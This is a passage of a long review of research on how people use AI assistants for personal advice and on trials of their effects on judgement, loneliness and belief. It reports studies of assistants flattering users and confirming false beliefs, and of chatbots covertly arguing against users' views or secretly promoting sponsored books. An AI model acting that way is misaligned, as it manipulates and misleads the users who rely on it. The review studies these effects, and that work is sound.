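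*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use of the assistant from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Economists at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote the paper with David Deming of Harvard, and none of them read the messages. According to OpenAI, the analysis covered 1.5 million conversations.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes how the company has continued the series. It draws a random sample of 100,000 conversations from each month. A language model removes names and other identifying details, and the company detaches the messages from users' accounts. Another model, GPT-5-mini, classifies each message using a fixed list of categories, with up to ten earlier messages as context. Researchers see only these labels. Before publishing the totals, OpenAI adds a little random noise to prevent anyone from working out whether a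 particular person is in the data.

Removing personal details is difficult. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. It found personal details in over 70 per cent of the queries, even though WildChat's publishers had already tried to remove such details.

OpenAI's sample also leaves out deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who have opted out of model training and people who give their age as under 18. Someone who asks about an affair may well delete the conversation, so the figures could understate the most personal uses. The age exclusion also removes many of the school-leavers who ask an assistant what to study.

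Shares of use also depend on whether messages or conversations are sampled. OpenAI now samples messages, whereas the 2025 study sampled conversations and picked one message from each, and the company notes that the shares differ somewhat as a result. Suppose a man has one conversation of 100 messages about his divorce and nine conversations of two messages each about recipes. The divorce accounts for 10 per cent of his conversations and 85 per cent of his messages.

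Researchers measure how often the classifier is wrong by comparing its labels with human ones. OpenAI did this with conversations from WildChat, so nobody had to read its customers' messages. One criticism, made on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, is that the 2025 study checked only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other. If WildChat had the same mix of topics as ChatGPT, only about three of the 149 would have been about relationships, too few to show how well the classifier recognises that topic.

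### How often people ask about relationships, careers and beliefs

Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. Only 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, according to a summary by United Nations University, but that is over 47 million messages a day out of a total of more than 2.5 billion.

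A small share of messages can come from a large share of people. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47 per cent of respondents had used ChatGPT for advice on health, 35 per cent for personal finances and 27 per cent for mental health support. These figures are compatible with the message counts. If all users send the same number of messages, and a quarter of them devote one message in 25 to a personal problem, those messages make up 1 per cent of the total.

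The most detailed recent figures on life decisions are in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, people asked what they themselves should do, for example whether to take a job. The four largest topics were:

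| Topic | Share of guidance conversations | Share of all conversations in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 1.6% |
| Career | 26% | 1.5% |
| Relationships | 12% | 0.7% |
| Personal finance | 11% | 0.6% |

Conversations that could change a person's beliefs are harder to count. Anthropic's categories include ethics and spirituality but not politics, and the study excluded requests for facts or for opinions in general terms. A person who asks whether immigration lowers wages may change their political views after reading the answer, but the study would not have counted the conversation as guidance. In OpenAI's data, the question would probably count as seeking information, the same category as a question about train times. The share of conversations that could change a belief is therefore unknown, and it may be much larger than the share in which people ask for advice.

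OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026, when ChatGPT had more than a billion users. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information were still the leading uses. Outside work, people still asked for information or clarification more often than they asked ChatGPT to carry out a task.

### Conversations that could weaken a user's judgement

An earlier Anthropic study, by Miles McCain and others (2025), examined how people use Claude for support and companionship, focusing on their emotional well-being. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead for conversations that could weaken people's judgement. They defined three risks: a user may come to believe something false, may leave moral judgements to the assistant, or may let it make decisions that depend on the user's own values. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly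 asked for the exact words of messages to romantic interests, sent them with little or no change, and came back for the next one.

The researchers sampled about 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. A small model discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these for each risk, from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped similar cases and wrote summaries for the researchers to read instead of the conversations.

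The most common severe risk was false belief, which the classifier found in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

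Assistants seldom made things up in the conversations that carried a risk of false belief. More often, they confirmed what users already suspected, such as a plot by colleagues, and the users built on the confirmation. In most groups of these conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange went on. This resembles the reinforcing spirals that communication researchers described for television and other media, but it happened within a single conversation.

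Anthropic's guidance study used a classifier to measure sycophancy and found it in 9 per cent of guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9 per cent when they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations with the same kinds of pressure, and tested them by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor. Many other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to this training.

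Records are good evidence of how an assistant behaves because they contain everything it wrote, but someone still has to decide which behaviour is bad. Sharma and colleagues' scale rates an assistant that regularly tells a user who is right and who is wrong as at least a moderate risk, and describes the ideal assistant as one that helps users clarify their own values. The guidance study, by contrast, compares good advice to that of a brilliant friend who speaks frankly, and such a friend might well tell someone that they had treated their sister badly.

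### When half the flags are false

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with an assistant, and a harmful pattern occurs in one of every 1,000. A classifier catches every real case and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other conversations. Each day it will flag 100,000 real cases and 99,900 harmless conversations (0.1 per cent of 99.9 million), so about half its flags are false, even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of conversations correctly.

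In general, if p is the share of conversations with the pattern, s the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With p at one in 1,000 and s at 100 per cent, the result depends heavily on f:

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False flags a day | Share of flags that are false |
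|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 50% |
| 1% | 999,000 | 91% |

If a company used such flags to offer users a counsellor, it would approach the wrong person half the time in the middle row. If it only wanted to know how common the pattern was, it could subtract the false flags, provided it knew the error rate. If it knew only that the error rate was between 0.05 and 0.15 per cent, the 199,900 flags could represent anything from about 50,000 to 150,000 real cases.

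Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against one person's 350 ratings, which covered 50 conversations on seven scales each. The classifier gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. That is respectable agreement on a difficult task, but mistaking a moderate case for a severe one would still count as being within one level. They also found that the first model, which was cheaper to run, discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three risks.

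Sharma and colleagues did not measure how often the whole procedure wrongly rates a conversation as severe. If it did so for 0.04 per cent of all conversations, the sample would contain about 600 such errors, and more than half of the roughly 1,140 severe cases of possible false belief would be errors. The classifier may also have missed severe cases, so the true figure could be higher. Some errors are visible in the results. A scale meant to find users who treat the assistant as an authority also flagged people who made the assistant call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn that their figures are not precise estimates.

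Checking 50 conversations isn't enough to establish how rarely a classifier wrongly flags harmless ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it flags less than 0.1 per cent of them, people would have to check about 3,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags. Reading a random 400 of the flagged conversations would be easier, and would give the share of false flags to within about five percentage points. But someone would then have to read several hundred accounts of private crises, which the automated procedure exists to avoid. Anthropic's guidance study limited its manual checks to conversations that users had given permission to review.

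### What happens outside the conversation

If Hanna asks an assistant whether to move in with Tomas and then closes the app, the record doesn't show whether she moved in. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who came back and described what they had done. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In another 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and immediately regretting it. These figures probably understate how often such things happen, because many people never report back and some don't realise they have been misled.

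User ratings are a poor substitute for knowing the outcome. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk had a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values were rated below average, probably because many of those users already regretted it.

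Hanna may also have asked her sister, a friend and a therapist. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22 per cent of people mentioned another source of support, and others may have had one without mentioning it. If Hanna moves in after all three and the assistant have told her to, her conversation with the assistant can't show how much its advice mattered.

The records also lack a comparison group. A friend who hears one side of a quarrel may also call the absent partner "toxic", but nobody has rated a million conversations between friends on the same scale. The records also leave out people who don't use assistants, so researchers can't compare their decisions with those of users. Even that comparison would be unreliable, because people who take their problems to an assistant may have more problems, or fewer friends to ask. Li and colleagues make the same point about loneliness. If a user becomes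 more isolated, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by asking users. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI surveyed users inside the app and linked heavy users' answers to automated labels of their conversations. This method can show whether people who confide in ChatGPT feel worse than other users, but not whether they felt worse before they began confiding in it. It also can't reach people who have stopped using the app.

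### Why the share of advice-seeking might rise

A rise in the share of conversations in which people ask an assistant for personal advice does not by itself show that people have come to depend on it, because the mix of users may have changed. Suppose early users ask for advice in 4 per cent of their conversations and later arrivals in 10 per cent, and everyone has the same number of conversations. If later arrivals go from 20 to 60 per cent of users in a year, the overall share rises from 5.2 to 7.6 per cent without anyone changing their habits.

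The mix of people who use ChatGPT has changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with typically female names now account for most use, and that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English. The share of messages from people over 35 has also risen in almost every country.

The advice share can also rise because other uses move elsewhere. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 conversations are requests for advice and 200 are about code. If all the coding moves to a separate tool, the advice share rises from 6 to 7.5 per cent, even though people ask for advice as often as before. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts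 fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. Some of that fall could be due to people moving their work to business accounts.

Following the same people over time removes the effect of new arrivals. OpenAI did this with a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, and found that users sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after joining than at the start. Because the data end in May, only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks could be followed for that long. If the average leaves out people who stopped using ChatGPT, it overstates the growth in a typical user's activity.

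Even a true rise in how often the same users ask for advice has several possible causes. Their needs may have changed, for example if a recession has made more of them worry about their jobs. The assistant may give better advice than before, so people sensibly ask it more often. Or its earlier answers may have made them less confident in their own judgement, or less inclined to ask a friend. Only the last would be a reason for concern, but all three could produce the same rise in the records.

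Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. A shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. But users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Without a randomised trial, the researchers could not separate these explanations from an effect of the new models.

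## Assistants: trials that follow users over weeks and months

Randomised trials have a comparison group, which conversation records lack. Since 2025, researchers have randomly assigned people to use different versions of an assistant, to use one that argued with them, or to go two weeks without one. Few of these trials lasted more than a month, so they are better evidence about the effects of a few conversations than of years of conversations.

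### Whether people act on the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The 2,302 participants, a representative sample of UK residents, each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, then talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models at the time. Most discussed a problem in their chosen area, while a randomly selected control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants reported what they had done.

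Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice. The figure was still above 60 per cent for high-stakes advice. A language model identified this advice by judging how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggestion was.

The assistant did not necessarily change what three quarters of these people did, since 59.5 per cent of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The difference of 16 percentage points doesn't measure influence either, because the two groups received different advice and some people would have acted the same way without any. To measure the influence of advice to ask for a pay rise, for example, researchers would have to give that advice to a random half of the people considering asking, and later ask everyone whether they had requested a rise.

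The trial also relied on people's own reports. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Trials that used real money found mixed results. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The two results are compatible because the AI's task in Hackenburg's study was to raise money, while Cheung's chatbots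 gave advice. If an adviser persuades some people to give more and others to give less, the average may not change.

Advice can also affect what people do without changing what they believe. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 for *What Would Jeeves Do?* and had a random subset discuss inflation and their household finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics much as it was, so a trial that tested only their understanding would have missed the effect.

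In the UK trial, following the advice brought no clear benefit. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In both groups, those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none.

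The trial found little sign of harm either. In every group, about 6 to 8 per cent of people got noticeably worse on short tests of depression or anxiety. But the researchers had added a filter that blocked potentially harmful replies, which 22 participants would otherwise have seen. The trial also covered only one conversation per person.

### Loneliness and the time people choose to spend

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

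People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. However, Fang and colleagues did not randomise how long people talked, and average use ranged from one to 28 minutes a day. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that can't account for later events. Somebody whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to the chatbot more and also be lonelier in the fourth week, even if the chatbot had no effect.

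The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. On a scale from 1 to 4, loneliness was 0.03 to 0.04 points lower with either voice than with text. Personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 points compared with a free choice of topic, but reduced emotional dependence.

Fang and colleagues adjusted even these comparisons for daily use, which the assignment had affected, so they are not purely random. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text used it for 4.4. If an expressive voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them lonelier, an analysis that holds daily use constant leaves out part of the harm. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole trial, but everyone had a chatbot, so either the chatbot or the season could explain the fall.

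The panel study *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The researchers questioned the same people repeatedly to see whether changes in chatbot use tended to come before changes in loneliness, or the reverse. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, greater use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not clearly predict a loss of connection.

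Knowing which change came first helps to rule out reverse causation, but both changes may still have a common cause. A bereaved person might turn to a chatbot within days and become loneliest months later, when friends have stopped calling. The researchers urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. The answer also depends on how they measured loneliness, which is another reason not to rely on either result alone.

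The best evidence on loneliness comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used AI socially.

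During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD relative to the one-day group, with a margin of error of about 0.09. The two-week group also saw more people in person (0.18 SD), but there was no clear effect on mood or general well-being. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an assistant. If that explains the result, an assistant could make people a little lonelier just by answering questions they would otherwise ask someone they know.

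But the participants knew which group they were in, and people paid to give up AI may look for company or expect to feel less lonely. The one-day group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Two weeks after the trial ended, the two-week group was 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group. This result is less reliable because 76 per cent of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with 66 per cent of the one-day group. If the less lonely members of the one-day group were too busy to reply, the gap would look bigger than it was.

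The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. A slow displacement of human contact would produce this pattern. But joining dates were not randomly assigned, so people who joined early may differ from later users in other ways.

### Flattery and memory

People may come back to an assistant more often if it flatters them. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in 2026. In their experiments, people who got advice on a personal conflict from a sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to resolve the conflict than people who got it from a less flattering one. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

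The sycophantic answers less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. This could explain why users were less willing to make up, although the researchers did not vary these mentions separately. Random assignment makes the immediate effect credible. But the experiments measured what people were willing to do, and someone who is unwilling to apologise after ten minutes with a chatbot may still apologise that evening.

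Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-term effects in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,400 American adults to 12 sessions with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral assistant, or to no assistant. They concluded that repeated flattery made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding. Dropout was similar in the three groups with an assistant, but at 15.7 per cent it was higher than the 10 per cent in the group without one, whose members had only two surveys to complete. Comparisons between the assistants are therefore more reliable than comparisons with no assistant.

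An assistant that remembers its users might influence them more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested two kinds of personalisation. It analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire the user had completed, and a third had neither.

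In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over the week, rated it as more competent and became more willing to act on its advice. Personalisation made no clear difference to closeness. After the first session, users of both personalised versions were less willing to act on the advice than the third group, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. The version with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so the cause was probably its instructions on how to personalise replies. In the UK trial, by contrast, giving GPT-4o personal information raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

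The effect of memory may grow over time. Users disclosed more about themselves in later sessions, and disclosure rose faster with the version that had memory. An assistant used daily for a year could gather far more information than any of these trials allowed.

Akbulut and colleagues also report that comfort with asking other people for advice fell among users of the unpersonalised version and the version with a memory, but not among users of the questionnaire version. Participants were assigned to versions at random, which supports attributing this difference to the versions. The difference was clear for asking experts and less certain for asking friends. The trial doesn't show that the assistant caused the fall, because every group used one. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships could also make people more reluctant to confide in a friend.

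### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most direct test of whether an assistant can slowly change beliefs is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026). They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each person a chatbot for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

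Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The smaller figure has a margin of error of about 0.06 SD by a rough calculation, which assumes that the three groups were equal in size and that people's views at the start and end had a correlation of 0.7. On those assumptions, the true effect of covert argument could be anything from slightly below zero to almost 0.10 SD. The trial is therefore strong evidence that covert argument had much less effect than an open conversation, but it doesn't show whether covert argument had any effect.

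### How long open persuasion lasts

Most studies of persuasion by AI measure opinions straight after a conversation. Hackenburg's earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), is one of the few that measured them again later. It found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month after British participants had discussed political issues with GPT-4o.

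In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) reports that conversations with an AI reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine and immigration policy, by 20 percentage points in the first experiment, and that the effect persisted for a month. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects lasting up to 21 days. Participants became less confident in their views when the AI argued against those views, but not more confident when it argued for them. The covert chatbot also argued against its users' views, so if this result holds generally, its task was the easier one.

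Some open conversations have smaller effects than 21 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes US trials in which a conversation of about six minutes changed support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. People may hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on an economic policy they rarely think about.

### Why the covert arguments had so little effect

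One possible reason is that the topic seldom came up. The effect of 0.034 SD is an average over everyone with the covert chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. If only a tenth of users mentioned it, the effect on them would have been 0.34 SD, about as large as that of an open conversation. The same average could also arise if everyone mentioned the policy several times but the chatbot's arguments were very weak.

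Conversation logs could distinguish them if the two chatbot groups were compared using only the people who raised the policy at least once. The two chatbots had behaved identically until a person first mentioned the policy, so the comparison would still be randomized. Comparing people who raised the policy often with people who rarely did would be less fair, since the first group probably cares more about it.

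The covert arguments were probably also less thorough. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined how conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was much smaller when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Belief still fell by about 12 points when the AI could supply facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade. Halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference, but even the short conversations contained nearly 600 words from the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise attribute AI's advantage over expert debaters to the amount of information it can supply quickly. A covert chatbot can't add 600 words on economic policy to a conversation about mortgages without being conspicuous.

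These two explanations could account for the whole gap. If a third of participants raised the policy once, and a passing argument had a third of the effect of a full conversation, the average effect would be 0.04 SD.

Fading may also explain some of the gap. Some of the covert arguments came weeks before the end of the trial, while the open conversation came after the period with the ordinary chatbot. If 40 per cent of the effect of an open conversation remains after a month, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD. That would still be four times the covert effect, so fading alone would not explain the whole gap.

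Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla had made a related point earlier with Chen and colleagues in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (2025). A message has to reach people before they can accept it, and an experiment that pays people to talk to a chatbot guarantees that it does. Karthik Tadepalli goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), where he argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. The absence of visible cases is some evidence against very large effects. But nobody would notice a one-percentage-point shift in public opinion without a comparison group, because opinion changes by that much for many other reasons.

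The argument about exposure is convincing for politics, which many users seldom discuss with an assistant. It is weaker for personal decisions, because someone who asks whether to take a job has chosen the topic and wants a detailed answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a free e-book with the help of either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the assistants nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books. Choosing a book is trivial compared with choosing a job, but the experiment shows that covert promotion can work when it concerns the decision the user is making.

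It is less clear how much an assistant influences political views when nobody has told it to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model instructed to argue for one side had a large effect on opinions, while one that only gave information had no detectable effect. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that opinions shifted even when the model had no instructions to persuade.

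### Whether eight weeks can rule out slow accumulation

The studies that provide the main evidence on assistants differ widely in length and in what they compared:

| Study | Length | Comparison | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal problem or hobbies | 75.6% and 59.5% reported following advice, no lasting difference in well-being |
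| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and three kinds of topic | Small differences in loneliness and dependence |
| *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* | 12 months | The same people over time, not randomised | Direction depends on the measure of loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks, follow-up after 2 more | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness down 0.10 SD |
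| Cheng and colleagues | Immediate | Sycophantic or less flattering model | Less willingness to repair a conflict |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions | Sycophantic, challenging, neutral or no assistant | Human interaction less satisfying after flattery |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Memory, questionnaire or no personalisation | No clear difference in closeness |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | 8 weeks | Covert argument or ordinary chatbot | Attitudes moved 0.034 SD |
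| Velez and colleagues, open | One conversation after 8 weeks | Open argument or ordinary chatbot | Attitudes moved 0.36 SD |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One conversation, follow-up after a month | Persuasive or no persuasive conversation | 36–42% of the effect remained |

The only study that lasted a year was not randomised, so we have to extrapolate to estimate whether small effects of assistants accumulate over years. For covert persuasion, the result from the model of a weekly push and a weekly loss depends on how fast the effect fades. If nothing fades, a shift of 0.034 SD after eight weeks would become 0.22 SD after a year and 1.1 SD after five years. If the effect fades as fast as that of an open conversation, 40 per cent of which is left after a month, about 81 per cent survives each week. The shift at eight weeks would then already be over four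 fifths of its maximum, and would never be much more than 0.04 SD.

The evidence on open persuasion therefore supports the view that covert effects level off early. But a single follow-up after a month can't show that the fading continues at the same rate. Perhaps 60 per cent of each effect disappears within days and the rest is permanent, much as the effect of the boosted bedtime clips mostly vanished at once and then faded slowly. In that case, 0.034 SD after eight weeks would grow to about 0.19 SD after a year.

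Velez and colleagues could test whether the effect lasts by surveying their participants again, but they would need a much larger sample. Eight weeks after the covert arguments stopped, the effect would be about 0.006 SD if it had faded by a fifth each week, and 0.034 SD if it had not faded. A trial would need about 20,000 people in each group to distinguish these two outcomes reliably, or 10,000 if it used good measurements of their earlier views.

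A longer trial would need far fewer people. After a year of covert argument, the two possibilities would differ by 0.18 SD, which a trial with about 500 people per group could detect if nobody dropped out. Deceiving people about politics for a year would be hard to justify, but an assistant's developer could instead keep a random group of consenting users on an older model whose answers on some policy differed measurably from the new model's, and survey both groups a year later.

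## Who can get the data, and on what terms

Only an assistant's developer can keep a random group of users on an older model for a year. University researchers who want to run that trial have to persuade the company to cooperate, or settle for evidence they can collect without its help.

### Four routes to evidence

| Route | What researchers can randomise | What they can observe | Cost | Who can stop it |
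|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working inside the company | Almost anything the service does | Everything users do on the service | Little per additional user | The company |
| Academic partnership | Changes the company accepts | What the company agrees to analyse or share | Company money and years of academics' time | The company |
| Browser extensions and paid switching of settings | The order and content of web pages, or settings that already exist | What participants see, plus surveys | $60–65 per participant in one large trial, plus software | The platform, the browser's owner or the participant |
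| Data that users request and donate | Nothing by itself | Volunteers' past activity, often over years | Payments to donors and the work of cleaning files | Each user, and the company if its files leave things out |

Company staff can run trials cheaply because the testing system already exists. They can also reanalyse old tests, as LinkedIn did to study how suggested contacts relate to job moves. But the company chooses which questions its staff study and which results it publishes, and outsiders can't tell how much that selection favours the company.

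A partnership with academics should reduce this problem, and the best account of how much it helps is about the Meta trials around the 2020 election. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years and sat in on about 350 online meetings. He explained his conclusions in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He considers the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he calls its independence "independence by permission" and does not recommend the project as a model.

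Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company and controlled the design, the interpretation and the final wording. Academics who work with a platform often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. These academics refused, so they had to rely on Meta's staff to analyse individual users' records while the academics checked the code.

Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also ruled out interventions that would have required new engineering, so the academics could test a chronological feed but not a ranking of their own. Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner can't say whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers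 would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. There was an innocent reason for this, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal. When the first four papers appeared, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the outside researchers as fully independent. Wagner thinks the company's public statements claimed more than the papers did. This doesn't make the null results wrong, but Meta helped decide which questions the public got answers to and when it got them.

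Outsiders who depend on a company's data may also miss mistakes in it. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* describes an earlier partnership in which Facebook accidentally left almost half of its American users out of a dataset. At least 110 researchers had received the data before Facebook admitted the error.

Researchers can use browser extensions to collect data without the company's cooperation. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, a progress report from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, gives the costs of one such project. The team had budgeted $20 for each person who installed its extension, but recruiting through social media advertisements cost $50 to $90 per person. The team then turned to market research firms, and over 250,000 people began a screening survey. Of every 1,000 who began it, about 60 installed the extension and 30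 kept it and completed the first questionnaire. Recruitment and payments cost $60 to $65 per participant, and the software cost over $400,000.

The whole project cost almost $1 million, or more than $250 for each of the 3,739 people who answered the last survey. The team thinks a future trial could halve the cost per participant. Finding out whether the effect of covert chatbot arguments fades would require 40,000 people, who would cost about $2.5 million to recruit and pay at the 2024 price.

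Paying people to change a setting, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, is cheaper, but the platform has to offer the setting. In Europe, EU law requires the largest platforms to keep offering at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither method suits dating apps well. An extension could reorder the profiles that Hanna sees on a website, but it couldn't change whether the app shows Hanna to Tomas, and most people use these apps on their phones, where the extension wouldn't work.

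Platforms can also obstruct outside data collection. In July 2021, Facebook removed the accounts of researchers who were collecting political advertisements without its permission, according to *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health*.

Data donation relies on the right of people in the EU to obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A volunteer could download three years of conversations with an assistant and give them to university researchers, who could ask the volunteer how the decisions in them turned out. That would cover a much longer period than any randomised trial of assistants so far. But people with something to hide won't donate, and the files usually record what a person did more fully than what the service didn't show them. A donor's conversations also contain the secrets of other people, who haven't agreed to share them.

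### What European law makes platforms hand over

Outsiders used to have easier access to public posts. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, now gives researchers a legal route to data.

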